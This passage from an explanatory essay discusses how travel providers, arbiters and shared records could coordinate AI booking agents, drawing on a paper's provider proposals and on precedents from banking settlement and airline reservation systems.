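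Eberhardt and Habiba claim no measured benefit from the shared record. In their test system, an agent that had restarted could use the record to answer a follow-up question, but they haven't built the parts that would check budgets and reserve rooms. They also checked a simplified model of two deals, which stayed within its limits in all of its possible states, of which there were up to 576. When they removed the budget check, the model overspent. This supports the rules for reserving money, but those rules would work just as well with ordinary messages. They think a shared record might still help within the airline, for example when an auditor needs to find out why it chose these hotels. It might also help companies that cooperate on one deal and have less to hide from each other, but they didn't examine such a case.

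### What providers would have to offer

Another approach is to change the external systems. *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2027; published in October 2026 ahead of its journal volume) proposes that software coordinating agents should record everything each task reads and writes, which it calls the task's footprint. It also proposes that external systems prepare for clients that make many requests at once and abandon a lot of them. The table applies the paper's five proposals to travel. The paper doesn't estimate the cost to providers, so the costs in the last column are inferred.

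| Proposal | Example | What the provider would bear |
|---|---|---|
| Accept an identifier for the whole task, pass it on to other services, and undo everything done under it | The firm cancels trip T12, and the hotel reverses the room, the parking and the airport shuttle together | Detailed records, and a loss if the shuttle company won't refund its part |
| Keep changes tentative until the client confirms them, or offer a way to compensate for them | The hotel holds a room until the firm confirms it | Lost sales while the room is on hold |
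| Make a change only if what the agent read is still true | The airline sells the seat only if the fare is still $620 | An extra check at each purchase, and more refused sales |
| Declare whether an operation only reads data, is safe to repeat or can be reversed, and how | The hotel names the operation that cancels a booking | Work to keep the descriptions accurate, and complaints when they are wrong |
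| Give each agent a private copy to work on, and merge the results later | Two agents plan trips with separate copies of the hotel's calendar | Storage, and a procedure for handling conflicts |

Private copies work better for software projects than for hotel bookings. A team can copy its code as often as it likes, but if a hotel has one room left, two agents with separate copies of its calendar could both plan a trip around that room. One of them would learn that the room was gone only when the copies were merged.

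Undoing a whole task is also harder when other people's agents have relied on it. In Mraz and colleagues' design, cancelling a task also undoes any tasks that read its results. In the earlier example, Ben's agent bought a train ticket because Ana's room had a spare bed. If different firms ran these agents, Ana's firm could trigger the reversal of a purchase belonging to Ben's firm by cancelling its own task. A provider would probably not give one client that power over another, and Ben's ticket is non-refundable anyway.

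Mraz and colleagues leave open how long providers should keep tentative changes. Automatic expiry would protect a hotel, but an agent's task may run for hours, and expiry could end one that is merely slow. A hotel that struggles to fill its rooms might accept longer holds to win business from firms with agents, but one that fills them easily probably has little reason to.

The paper's experiments don't test any of these proposals with an outside provider. The researchers had Claude models work on four coding tasks, with five runs per setup. On one task, running agents in parallel in a planned order saved about 40% of the time but caused conflicts. A revised plan that accounted for what the agents read and wrote succeeded, and was still 1.23 times as fast as running the agents one by one. This is evidence for tracking reads and writes within one team's own files, but it doesn't show that an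 airline would find it worthwhile to accept task identifiers.

### Lessons from banking and air travel

Banks have solved a problem much like booking a flight and a room together. In 1974, the German bank Herstatt closed after other banks had paid it Deutsche marks, but before it had paid them the dollars it owed in return. CLS, a settlement system launched in 2002, completes both sides of a currency trade at the same time. Each bank pays its currency into CLS, and if one doesn't pay, the other gets its money back. Banks accept this because any of them could be left unpaid.

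CLS can do this because it holds both payments in its own accounts. An arbiter for trips would need the same control over the seat and the room. Tour operators come close, since they contract for blocks of seats and rooms in advance and sell them as packages. In return, they often bear the cost of whatever they don't sell. Most airlines and hotels would have to give up some control over their stock before an independent arbiter could offer the same guarantee.

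Shared systems can also give their owners too much power. From 1976, American Airlines and United placed terminals for their reservation systems in travel agencies. The terminals could book seats on other airlines but tended to list their owner's flights first. US regulators banned biased displays in 1984. They dropped the rules in 2004, when US airlines no longer owned the systems and many passengers booked online. An arbiter run by a hotel chain could similarly favour the chain's own agents. Regulators or contracts could require neutral rules, and auditors could test the arbiter by sending it matching requests from different firms. The airline case suggests that such requirements may come late, because travel agencies had used the terminals for eight years before the ban.

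Unused holds are harder to control when the agents belong to many firms. Suppose 30 people are going to the same conference, and each person's agent holds a room at three hotels while it compares them. The hotels have 90 rooms off sale for 30 guests. If the agents belong to 30 firms, no firm's arbiter can detect this. The hotels can shorten holds, require deposits and limit the number of rooms per client. A limit works only if a hotel knows who owns each agent, since an owner could otherwise start more agents. The signed identities in the card networks' programmes could help hotels identify owners. Airlines already charge travel agencies for duplicate and speculative bookings. They can collect these charges because agencies need accreditation and settle ticket sales through shared billing systems.

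Privacy is harder to protect in a central system. An arbiter that checked everyone's trips would learn who travels where, with whom and on what budget. AP2 limits this by having agents reveal only the conditions that each company needs to check. But a company that receives only part of the information can't enforce a limit that depends on all of it. Some checks need little information, though. A budget ledger needs prices but not the names of hotels, and a hotel can allocate its last room without knowing anyone's budget. So it is usually simplest to leave each check to whoever already has the information for it.

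A central arbiter can also fail and stop every purchase that depends on it. On 24 February 2021, an operational error at the US Federal Reserve interrupted its main payment services for several hours. Paxos Commit wouldn't protect an arbiter against a mistake that affects all its copies. Firms with their own quotas could still buy during an outage. An outage also does less damage when arbiters are separate, because if one hotel's booking system goes down, agents can still book a room at another.
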